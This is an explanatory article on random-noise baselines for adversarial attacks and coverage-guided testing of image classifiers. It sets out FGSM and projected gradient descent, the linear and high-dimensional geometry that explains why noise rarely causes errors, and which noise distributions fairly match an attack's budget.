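# Random-noise baselines for adversarial attacks and coverage-guided testing of neural networks

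## What is a random-noise baseline, and what is it compared with?

A random-noise baseline measures how often a neural network errs when researchers add random noise of limited size to its inputs. They compare it with the results of methods that choose the change more carefully. Adversarial attacks search for a small change that makes the network err, and coverage-guided test generators search for inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not. The search has helped if it finds errors that noise of the same size misses. If noise does just as well, the search may not have helped, or the experiment may be faulty.

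Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes a list of d numbers and returns a score for each of several classes; its prediction is the class with the highest score. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities, usually scaled between 0 and 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072.

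The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that a comparison permits. What a given ε allows depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The maximum norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in an 8-bit image move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others.

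The epsilon ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. It is round in the Euclidean norm and a cube with sides of length 2ε in the maximum norm. The cube's corners lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from x (28ε for an MNIST digit), where d is the number of input coordinates, so the same ε permits very different changes in the two norms. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a point in the ball that is a valid image, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and that the classifier puts in a wrong class. This definition assumes that a change of at most ε does not alter what the image truly shows, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains.

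### Two gradient attacks and a test generator

A gradient attack uses a loss L(x, y), which grows as the classifier gets worse at giving x its correct label y. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L. This gradient has d components, one per input coordinate, and the sign of each component shows whether slightly increasing that coordinate raises or lowers the loss.

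Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once, throws away everything except the signs, and moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Unless pixels are clipped to stay between 0 and 1, the result is a corner of the cube. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, no other point in the cube raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deeper networks are only roughly linear, but a single step caused high error rates in many of them too, including 89.4% on an MNIST network at ε = 0.25 and 87.15% on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1. Carlini and colleagues later warned against relying on this method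 alone, because a defence can distort the gradient near an image and defeat a single step while errors remain elsewhere in the cube.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack in the maximum norm. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a starting point x₀ at random in the epsilon ball around x.
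2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every coordinate by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the ball. In the maximum norm this is plain clipping: a coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the limit.
4. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

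Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the final values were close together, with no outliers.

Current settings look much the same. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε each, starting from x plus noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε in every coordinate. The steps add up to 5ε, enough to cross the cube twice. For its robustness scores, the paper runs the attack from three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image. Some papers start at x itself and still call the method projected gradient descent, while others call that version the basic iterative method.

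Projected gradient descent still works against undefended models. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), the attack at ε = 8/255 made the performance of five existing detectors of AI-generated images collapse. For three of them, the scores for real and fake images no longer differed.

Coverage-guided test generators come from software testing. The generator mutates an input, runs the network on the result, and keeps the mutant for further mutation if it raises a coverage measure, such as the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated above a threshold. It also records every mutant that causes the network to make an error. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes this loop.

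### The baseline itself

In its commonest form the baseline adds an independent random number to every coordinate:

x′ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) defines the random-noise baseline this way and places the definition beside the formulas for the two gradient attacks. The baseline uses no gradient, score or other knowledge of the network. It is also the starting point of projected gradient descent, so it is equivalent to that attack with zero steps. Anything the attack finds beyond the baseline, from the same number of starts, is due to the gradient.

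Each draw of random noise has some chance p of causing an error on a given input. With N draws per input, an experimenter can report either the share of all draws that caused an error or the share of inputs on which at least one draw did. These two figures can differ greatly, and only the second is comparable with an attack success rate, which is also a share of inputs.

Blind sampling and random search are easy to confuse. In blind sampling, the draws are independent, so none depends on how the model answered earlier ones. Random search, an optimisation technique that Rastrigin introduced in 1963, makes a random change, keeps it if it improves the objective, and otherwise discards it. The next change starts from the result. The proposed changes are random, but the model's scores determine which ones are kept. Andriushchenko and colleagues built their Square Attack this way. It uses no gradients,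 yet it beat gradient-based attacks on some standard benchmarks, and a footnote in their paper distinguishes random search from random sampling inside the permitted region. Random search is therefore an attack in its own right and makes a poor baseline, since a method that only ties with it may still be very good.

Many papers do not clearly separate the two. Carlini and colleagues use "random search" for a procedure that draws random points far from the original input and, each time one causes an error, restricts later draws to smaller distances. By the definitions here, this procedure falls between the two, because the model's outputs affect the distance of the next draw but not its direction.

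### Control, check and rival

Researchers use the baseline in three ways. The first is as a control, to separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from the effect of its size. Any classifier fails if the change is big enough, so a failure under attack could in principle be due to size alone. Random noise of the same size changes the input by the same amount but isn't aimed at causing an error. Kalaria and colleagues use the contrast slightly differently, to test detectors. A good detector should flag an attacked image but not a merely noisy one, since noise usually leaves the classifier's answer correct.

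Random noise can also expose a faulty attack. When an attack finds no errors, the network may be robust or the attack may be broken, and the result alone doesn't show which. If random sampling finds an error inside the same ball, the attack missed it. The attack may still be broken even if random sampling finds nothing.

The third use is in software testing, where noise is a baseline that a test generator has to outperform. Each draw takes one pass through the network, with no gradient to compute and no activations to store. Some test generators also rely on noise. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) mutates images by adding white noise, with an optional limit on how far a mutant may drift from its original in the maximum norm. Without coverage feedback, this design is more or less blind sampling, so a comparison with noise helps show whether the feedback justifies its extra computation.

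Studies of test generators sometimes include a random baseline. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes a study that compared purely random generation with two more systematic strategies. Both used covering arrays, compact sets of tests that include every combination of a few factors at a time, and one added a guided search by simulated annealing.

### From the noise tables of 2013 to the checklist of 2019

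The comparison dates from the start of the modern literature on adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a gradient-based optimiser to search for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that would make a network misclassify an image. They measured each change by its root-mean-square size per pixel, which can be compared directly with the standard deviation of Gaussian noise.

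In the cleaner of their two noise comparisons they split the MNIST training images into halves of 30,000 and trained three small networks, two on the first half (A and B) and one on the second (C). They then fed each network the MNIST test images in several versions. The error rates were these:

| Version of the test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
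| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial for one of the other two networks, size about 0.06 | 6.25–8.2% | 8.2–26.2% | 5.1–5.9% |
| Adversarial for this network, size about 0.06 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random noise of the same size as the attack raised the error rate by at most half a percentage point. The attack's error rate was 100% because the optimiser kept going until every image was misclassified. The surprising result is how small a change this took, about 0.06. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits under Gaussian noise of size 1, some sixteen times larger. A person can hardly read them, yet the network's accuracy was still 51%.

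The fourth row may be the most informative. Its images carry perturbations designed for a different network, so they are neither random nor tailored to the network under test. They still did at least twice as much damage as noise of the same size. This suggests that the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size, and that part of the harmful direction is common to networks that share no training images.

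The experiment has gaps as a baseline for today's purposes. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so its size matches the attack's only on average, not in every draw. The tables give one error rate for each noise level but not the number of draws per image. The networks were very small, even for 2013. The authors concluded only that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

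A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues ran a noise comparison that readers can easily mistake for the same thing, but they used noise as a control for training, not as an attack. An MNIST network trained on fast-gradient-sign examples had an error rate of 17.9% on such examples at ε = 0.25, against 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without them. To test whether any disturbance during training would help as much, they trained one network on images in which each pixel moved by either plus or minus ε at random (sign noise) and another on images with uniform noise between −ε and ε, then attacked both with the fast gradient sign method. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as for the network trained without adversarial examples or noise.

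This shows that training on random noise does little to help a network resist an adversarial attack. The experiment doesn't measure how often adding random noise to an image fools a network. Neither does another test in the same paper, in which a network assigned confident labels to 98.35% of 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise. Those images weren't made by adding noise to digits, so they fall outside any epsilon ball around a real input.

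By 2018 the problem had shifted from proving that attacks work to detecting when they fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples still existed but the gradients no longer led to them. The paper lists several warning signs of masking. One is that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points within the epsilon ball finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

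A year later, Carlini and colleagues made this a routine check. Their checklist for evaluating defences includes the item "Attack with random noise of the correct norm", with ten thousand or more draws for each input. The noise must stay within the same budget, measured in the same norm, as the attack it is compared with. The Gaussian noise of 2013 did so only on average. Carlini and colleagues place the item among special cases that many evaluations can skip, but random noise also appears in their list of severe flaws, as one of several weaker attacks that a tailored attack should outperform. An evaluation passes the check if the random draws succeed less often than an attack with full access to the model.

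## Why does random noise fail where an attack of the same size succeeds?

Random noise raises a classifier's score through some input coordinates and lowers it through others, and over thousands of coordinates these effects nearly cancel. An attack chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up. This difference in effect is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, and much of the theory for deeper networks extends that calculation.

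### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes and the score

f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

Each input coordinate xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the sign of the score f(x) decides the class. Suppose x has a positive score and is classified correctly. A change to x then causes an error only if it lowers the score by more than f(x), the margin of x.

In the maximum norm, the strongest attack on this classifier is the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the score is w itself, so each coordinate moves against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. The most that the attack can achieve, its reach, is

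reach = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

Uniform noise changes the score by Σ wᵢuᵢ, where each uᵢ lies between −ε and ε. Each uᵢ has mean zero and variance ε²/3, so the average change in the score is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, which gives a standard deviation of

σ = ε‖w‖₂/√3

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The attack's reach is therefore √3·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations of the noise. If all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ equals √d and the reach is √(3d) standard deviations. That is 96 for a CIFAR-10 image. It is 672 for an image of 224 × 224 colour pixels (d = 150,528), a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

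For example, if every weight is 1 and ε is 1, the attack shifts the score of a CIFAR-10 image by 3,072. The noise also makes 3,072 separate changes to the score, each half a unit in size on average, but they mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 32.

If a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 5% of the attack's reach, the attack needs only 5% of its budget to cause an error. Random noise must shift the margin by 0.05 × 96 = 4.8 standard deviations to do the same. That shift is a sum of many independent terms, so it closely follows a normal distribution, and p, the chance that one draw causes an error, is about 8 in 10 million.

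The same calculation for other sizes of image, again with equal weights, shows how strongly p depends on both the dimension and the margin:

| Input | d | Reach in standard deviations | p at a margin of 1% of the reach | p at a margin of 5% of the reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 48 | 31% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 96 | 17% | 8 in 10 million |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 672 | 9 in a trillion | about 10⁻²⁴⁷ |

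As images get larger, the attack gets stronger but noise does not get weaker. Uniform noise moves an input about ε/√3 towards the boundary between the classes in Euclidean distance, whatever the dimension d, while the equal-weight attack moves it ε√d. At ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, these distances are 0.018 and 1.74. The range of margins at which only the attack succeeds therefore widens with image size.

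With more than two classes, an input has one boundary for each rival class, and the chance of an error is at most the sum of the chances of crossing each boundary. With nine rivals, each 4.8 standard deviations away, p is at most 7 in a million. For a deep network, w is the gradient of the right class's score minus a rival's, and the calculation holds as long as that gradient changes little between the image and its noisy copies.

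### The √d gap in the Euclidean norm

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a similar result for changes measured in the Euclidean norm. They compared two lengths. One is the distance from an input to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The other is the radius at which random points on a sphere around the input cross the boundary with some chosen probability q. (Their symbol for this probability is ε, but it isn't a perturbation budget.)

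For a linear classifier and any q below 1/12, they showed that the average noise radius lies between

√d / √(2 ln(2/q)) and √d / √(1 − 12q)

times the average distance to the boundary. If q is 1%, the limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, noise therefore has to be 17 to 59 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before one draw in a hundred causes an error.

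Random noise fails because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. If a random change in d dimensions has length R, the part that points straight at the boundary has a typical length of R/√d. The rest runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't bring the input any closer to it. The typical length doesn't depend on the model's weights because the change is drawn from a sphere, which, unlike a cube, is the same in every direction.

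Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST 4s and 5s, using a linear support vector machine, which is fitted to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. They scaled every image to a Euclidean length of 1. The smallest adversarial perturbation had an average length of 0.08, while noise had to reach an average length of 0.97 before 1% of draws changed the answer. Noise of that size is about as long as the image and longer than 0.72, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit. The ratio of 12 between noise and attack matches the normal approximation, since one draw in a hundred exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and √784/2.33 is 12.

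Support vector machines with quadratic and cubic boundaries resisted both adversarial perturbations and random noise better, but the ratio between the two lengths hardly changed. The smallest adversarial perturbations averaged 0.19 for quadratic boundaries and 0.24 for cubic ones, and the corresponding noise lengths were 2.15 and 2.51.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the term semi-random noise for the range of cases between a random direction and a fully free choice of direction. The attacker is given a random subspace, which is a limited set of directions and their combinations, and picks the worst change inside it. For a linear classifier, a random subspace of m dimensions captures about √(m/d) of the length of w, so the smallest change within it that causes an error is about √(d/m) times the smallest change overall. This ratio is √d when m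 = 1, which is pure noise, and 1 when m = d, which is the unrestricted attack.

Between the two extremes, a little freedom helps an attacker a lot. On a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is 55 for a single random direction. It drops to 10 when the attacker can combine 31 random directions, 1% of the total, and to 2 with a quarter of all directions. For nonlinear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds that run between the same two extremes and depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves.

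### Other norms, and boundaries that are only nearly flat

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the linear result to uniform noise in the ball of any norm in a large family. The ℓₛ norm of a change is (Σ|uᵢ|ˢ)^(1/s). It is the Euclidean norm for s = 2 and approaches the maximum norm as s grows without limit. For a linear classifier, the noise size that causes errors with a fixed small probability exceeds the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of about

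d^(1/s) · ‖w‖ₜ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/s + 1/t = 1

up to constants that depend on the chosen probability. Setting s = 2 gives √d again. In the maximum norm the factor becomes ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the same ratio as in the linear case above.

If w points in a random direction, the factor is proportional to √d for every s above 1. In the maximum norm it is about 0.8√d, so against a classifier with such weights the attack reaches 77 standard deviations on a CIFAR-10 image. The 96 in the running example is the maximum because equal weights give the highest ratio.

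To extend the result to deep networks, Franceschi and colleagues assume that the boundary is nearly flat around each image. It has to stay between two planes parallel to the boundary at its nearest point, one slightly closer to the image and the other slightly farther away. If the planes lie at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the distance to the nearest point, the predicted factor changes by at most the same proportions.

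The boundary has to stay between the planes out to the distance at which noise begins to cause errors. That distance is far larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation, typically by a factor of order √d. The condition only needs to hold for most random points, so a boundary that bends sharply in a few rare directions does little harm to the prediction. As evidence, the paper shows that the boundary of a network trained on ImageNet is close to a straight line in two-dimensional slices taken along random directions.

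The measurements support the assumption for the networks of that period. Franceschi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and fitted a constant, about 0.72, to its behaviour under noise. They then applied the formula, with the same constant, to VGG-19, a deep network that classifies ImageNet photographs. On 200 images, the formula closely predicted how much uniform noise the network could tolerate in every norm they tried.

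They also used the formula to predict how coarsely one can round an image's colour values, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. Most images kept their label with only 3 bits per value, which visibly degrades a picture. The formula was less accurate when they added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. Some images with many white pixels tolerated more of this noise than the predicted upper limit. The formula assumes that the network's boundary is randomly oriented with respect to these pixels, which may not be true because white pixels often belong to the background.

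### How fast the chance of an error falls

The results so far concern how large the noise must be. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, instead fixed its size and asked how often it causes an error. Suppose that an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary and that the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius ε, at least as large as r. Then

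p ≤ ½ (1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2)

The errors fill the part of the ball beyond the boundary, a cap cut off by a plane. In two or three dimensions, a plane near the centre cuts off a large share of the ball. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all the volume lies very close to the parallel plane through the centre, so moving the boundary even slightly away from the centre leaves almost none of the volume beyond it.

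For d = 3,072 the bound gives these limits:

- With noise twice as large as the distance to the boundary, p is at most about 10⁻¹⁹².
- At five times the distance, the limit is 3 × 10⁻²⁸.
- At ten times, it is 1 in 10 million.
- At fifty times, close to √d, it reaches 27%.

When ε equals r, the ball touches the boundary at a single point, so p is zero, but an attack of that size can still reach that point.

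The dimension appears in the exponent, so p falls exponentially as d grows, as long as the ratio of r to ε stays fixed. That condition matters in the maximum norm because, if each coordinate may move by a fixed ε, the Euclidean length of the noise grows with √d. Sutton and colleagues warn that this growth affects how fast p falls. In the linear case, for example, uniform noise in the cube does equally well in any number of dimensions at a fixed Euclidean distance from the boundary, and p falls only if that distance grows as fast as the attack's reach.

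This picture differs from the "pockets" of Szegedy and colleagues because every point beyond a flat boundary is an error, which makes the region of errors enormous. Random draws miss it because so little of it lies inside the ball. For the same reason, once an attack has pushed an image well past the boundary, random noise rarely brings it back.

A classifier can be accurate and stable under random noise even when nearly every input lies close to its boundary. Sutton and colleagues built a simple model that shows this. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls lie a short distance on either side of a flat boundary, so the balls overlap. In many dimensions, nearly all points of a ball lie at almost the same distance from the boundary as its centre. They are therefore on the correct side, and a change only slightly longer than that distance can move almost any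 of them across. Random noise fails to move them across even when it is much longer.

The model also explains universal perturbations, which are single changes that cause errors on most images when added to them. In the model, a change that pushes one point clearly past the boundary does the same to nearly every other point of its class, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. Images of the same class therefore share a harmful direction, but a random direction is still unlikely to be harmful.

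### What Sutton and colleagues measured

Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial attacks on four image collections. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and a German collection of traffic signs, and trained a separate network on each pair. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, both mid-2010s designs.

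For every image that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image in that direction, trying 256 lengths up to a Euclidean distance of 5. The shortest length that caused an error counted as the smallest adversarial perturbation. For each successful attack, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations of the image from a Euclidean ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the attack's length. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if at least one draw caused an error.

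The table gives results on images outside the training set. The first row of percentages gives the share of correctly classified images on which the attack worked. The rows below give shares of those attackable images. For the three smaller collections, each figure is the median over several pairs of classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
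| Input dimensions | 3,072 | 784 | 2,700 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Attack | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Noise, 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | virtually none | virtually none |
| Noise, 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | virtually none | virtually none |
| Noise, 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Noise of the same length as the attack succeeded even less often, fooling a network on at most 0.26% of the attackable test images for any of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. These shares also overstate how often noise works, because an image counted as fooled if just one of 2,000 draws succeeded. In one example, noise ten times as long as the attack fooled the network on 83 of 2,000 draws for a picture of a cat and on 4 of 2,000 for an aeroplane.

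ImageNet has by far the most input dimensions and by far the lowest success rates for noise, which fits the general direction of the theory, but the exact numbers do not fit. For a flat boundary and noise ten times as long as the distance to it, the bound allows an error on at most 1 draw in 10 million for CIFAR-10. With 2,000 draws, noise should have succeeded on no more than about 0.02% of the images, but it succeeded on 41%. The discrepancy is far greater for ImageNet.

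Part of the explanation is probably that the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. It moved only along the gradient at the original image, and a curved boundary may be closer in another direction. If the true distance on CIFAR-10 were a third of the recorded one, noise of ten times the recorded length would be thirty times the true distance, and about 3% of draws would succeed. At least one of 2,000 draws would then succeed on almost every image. A stronger attack would probably have found shorter perturbations, so the table may understate the gap between noise and attack.

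In the cat example, the largest noise also pushed the image outside the valid range. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, but the noise changed some of them by as much as 1.83, and the researchers clipped the result only for display, not for the network. A linear approximation around the original image is unlikely to hold for changes that large.

Of all the CIFAR-10 class pairs, cats and dogs had the shortest measured attacks, with an average length of 0.35 on test images. For uniform noise at an ordinary budget of ε = 8/255, the linear calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.018 for an image's movement towards a flat boundary. An image at the average distance is therefore about 19 standard deviations from an error. Even if the true distance were a third of 0.35, the image would be more than 6 standard deviations away.

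The same geometry helps explain why training on random noise gives so little protection, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST. Noisy training images almost never cross the boundary, so training on them does little to move it. Sutton and colleagues repeated the experiment on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, using much larger noise, up to ±1 on every colour value. For automobiles against birds, accuracy on test images fell from 96.7% to 88.4%, while the share of correctly classified images open to attack rose from 86% to 99%. For aeroplanes against automobiles, the share open to attack fell from 87% to 74%, but accuracy also fell, from 96.5% to 84%.

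### When the gap closes

Random noise comes much closer to matching an attack when the input has few dimensions. In the earlier example of an input whose margin is 5% of the attack's reach, with equal weights, about 19% of random draws cause an error at d = 100 and about 39% do at d = 10. With a single input coordinate, 47.5% do, because nearly every draw with the right sign is large enough. An attack on a classifier that uses ten sensor readings therefore has little room to outperform noise.

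A large input can behave like a small one if most of the weight rests on a few coordinates. In the maximum norm, (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)² acts as the effective number of coordinates, and it equals d when all weights have the same size. If only 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values have nonzero weights, all of the same size, then p at a 5% margin is 19%, as for a classifier with 100 inputs. Franceschi and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that uses only one coordinate. Concentrating the weight makes no such difference for noise from a Euclidean ball, because the factor is √d for any w.

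Real networks lie between these extremes. Sutton and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 attacks as concentrated in a few pixels, but the lengths they report suggest the attacks are less concentrated than that. Dividing the average sum of absolute changes by the average Euclidean length gives between 31 and 35 for every pair of classes, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 to 1,200 effective coordinates out of 3,072. Because the attack follows the gradient, this ratio also holds for the gradient.

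With a ratio of 33, a sign attack would reach about 57 standard deviations instead of 96. A margin of 5% of that reach would be 2.9 standard deviations, and p would be about 0.2%, more than two thousand times its value in the running example. The equal-weight calculation therefore overstates how badly noise does at a given share of the attack's reach, although noise still fails on the great majority of draws.

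The gap can also close in any number of dimensions if the inputs cluster close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with two half-balls, one for each class, whose flat sides face each other across the boundary. For noise of a fixed size, p falls exponentially with d if a fixed distance separates the flat sides, but settles at a constant if they touch. This is because, when they touch, the typical distance from a point to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, at the same rate as the part of the noise that points towards the boundary. The constant is 25% for noise with the same radius as the half-balls, and still about 3% for noise a tenth as large.

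Sutton and colleagues conclude that a margin between the data and the boundary keeps random sampling from finding adversarial examples. If a classifier had no margin, ordinary noise would reveal its fragility. But margins vary within a data set, and some images always lie much closer to the boundary than the rest. In the equal-weight example for CIFAR-10, an image with a margin of 1% of the attack's reach fails on 17% of draws, while one with a margin of 10% fails on fewer than 1 in 10²¹. So when noise causes a few errors on an otherwise stable network, they probably come from images that the network was already close to getting wrong.

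## Which kind of random noise is a fair match for an attack?

"Random noise of size ε" can mean several distributions, and some cause errors thousands of times as often as others. For an attack bounded in the maximum norm, the closest match is usually sign noise, which moves every coordinate by plus or minus ε at random. Uniform noise is more common, but its Euclidean length is only 58% of that of an attack that moves every coordinate by the full ε.

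### Noise inside the cube

Uniform noise changes each coordinate by an amount drawn independently from [−ε, ε]. CleverHans, a Python library of attacks, implements this and describes it as "a weak attack". Each change has variance ε²/3, so the noise across d coordinates has a Euclidean length of about ε√(d/3), compared with ε√d for the fast gradient sign method. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the two lengths are 1.00 and 1.74.

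The mismatch is easy to overlook because the two perturbations have almost the same maximum norm. The largest of 3,072 uniform draws is nearly always within 1% of ε, but the average magnitude of the draws is only half of ε.

Sign noise removes the mismatch. It adds either ε or −ε to each coordinate with equal probability. In code, one can draw a random vector that is symmetric around zero, keep only the signs and multiply them by ε. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents another attack library, describes one single-step attack whose random start uses the signs of a Gaussian vector and another whose random start uses uniform noise. Sign noise always lands on a corner of the cube, and the corners are the only points of the cube at distance ε√d from its centre, so no other noise matches the fast gradient sign method in both norms.

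Gaussian noise must be clipped to fit the cube. If each change is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε and clipped to [−ε, ε], about a third of the coordinates end up at the limit. The length of the noise is then 0.72ε√d, between those of uniform noise and sign noise. With a larger standard deviation, more coordinates reach the limit and the noise approaches sign noise.

Attacks don't always use their full length either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied a single gradient step of size α that starts from uniform noise and ends with clipping to the cube. For α between 0 and 2ε, they showed that the average length is at most

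√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At α = 0 only the noise remains, and the formula gives a length of ε√(d/3). At α = 2ε the step takes every coordinate to the limit from any starting point, so the length is ε√d. At 1.25ε, a step size that earlier work recommended, the length is about 0.89ε√d, so sign noise, with length ε√d, is slightly longer than the attack at this step size. In a check with 1,000 random starts, the bound got tighter as the dimension grew.

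No perturbation inside the cube can be longer than ε√d. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes a training method that adds a full gradient step to noise drawn from [−2ε, 2ε], and proves that the result is longer on average than a sign step. Such perturbations must leave the cube, so they would be an unfair baseline for an attack that has to stay inside it.

Sign noise samples only the corners, so it would miss errors confined to small regions of the interior, which uniform noise could find. Andriushchenko and Flammarion provide some indirect evidence that this drawback matters little. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on examples from projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255, once in the usual way and once after moving every perturbation to a corner. Under a strong attack, the networks were 50.48% and 50.64% accurate, respectively, so training on interior points brought no measurable benefit. But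 the experiment used corners found by gradient search and did not test random ones.

### What the choice does to the running example

In the running example, a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights and a margin of 5% of the attack's reach is 4.8 standard deviations of uniform noise from an error. Sign noise has a standard deviation √3 times as large, so the same image is 2.77 standard deviations from an error. The chance p that one draw causes an error rises from 8 in 10 million to about 3 in 1,000, a factor of about 3,500.

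The table compares the main distributions at ε = 8/255. The last two rows use noise from a Euclidean ball.

| Noise | Euclidean length | Largest change to one coordinate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the cube | 1.00 | just under ε | 8 in 10 million |
| Gaussian with standard deviation ε, clipped at ±ε | 1.25 | ε | 6 in 100,000 |
| Sign noise | 1.74 | ε | 3 in 1,000 |
| Euclidean ball of radius ε | 0.03 | about 0.07ε | 0 |
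| Euclidean ball of radius ε√d | 1.74 | about 3.7ε | 3 in 1,000 |

The gain is larger when errors are rarer. Under a normal distribution, p falls roughly exponentially with the squared distance, and sign noise cuts the squared distance to a third. For an MNIST digit with a 5% margin, p rises about tenfold, from 0.8% to 8%. For an ImageNet photograph with a 1% margin, p rises from 9 in a trillion to 5 in 100,000, a factor of nearly six million.

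Unequal weights also reduce the gain. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Sutton and colleagues, the gradients had a ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ratio of about 33, compared with 55 for equal weights. At that ratio and a 5% margin, p is 0.2% for uniform noise and 5% for sign noise. The linear calculation is also less reliable for sign noise, because the error of a linear approximation tends to grow with the squared length of the noise, which is three times as large for sign noise as for uniform noise.

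### Noise in a Euclidean ball

For an attack with a Euclidean budget R, the noise should come from a ball of radius R. Dividing a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers by its length and multiplying by R gives a point on the ball's surface, where d is the number of input dimensions. The vector's distribution is the same in every direction, so the point is uniform on the surface. Multiplying that point by U^(1/d), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, gives a uniform point inside the ball.

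Researchers use both versions. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) starts a gradient step from a point drawn uniformly from inside the ball, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Source code for rai_toolbox.perturbations.init* includes a function that draws such points. Foolbox, another attack library, offers Gaussian and uniform noise scaled to a fixed Euclidean length.

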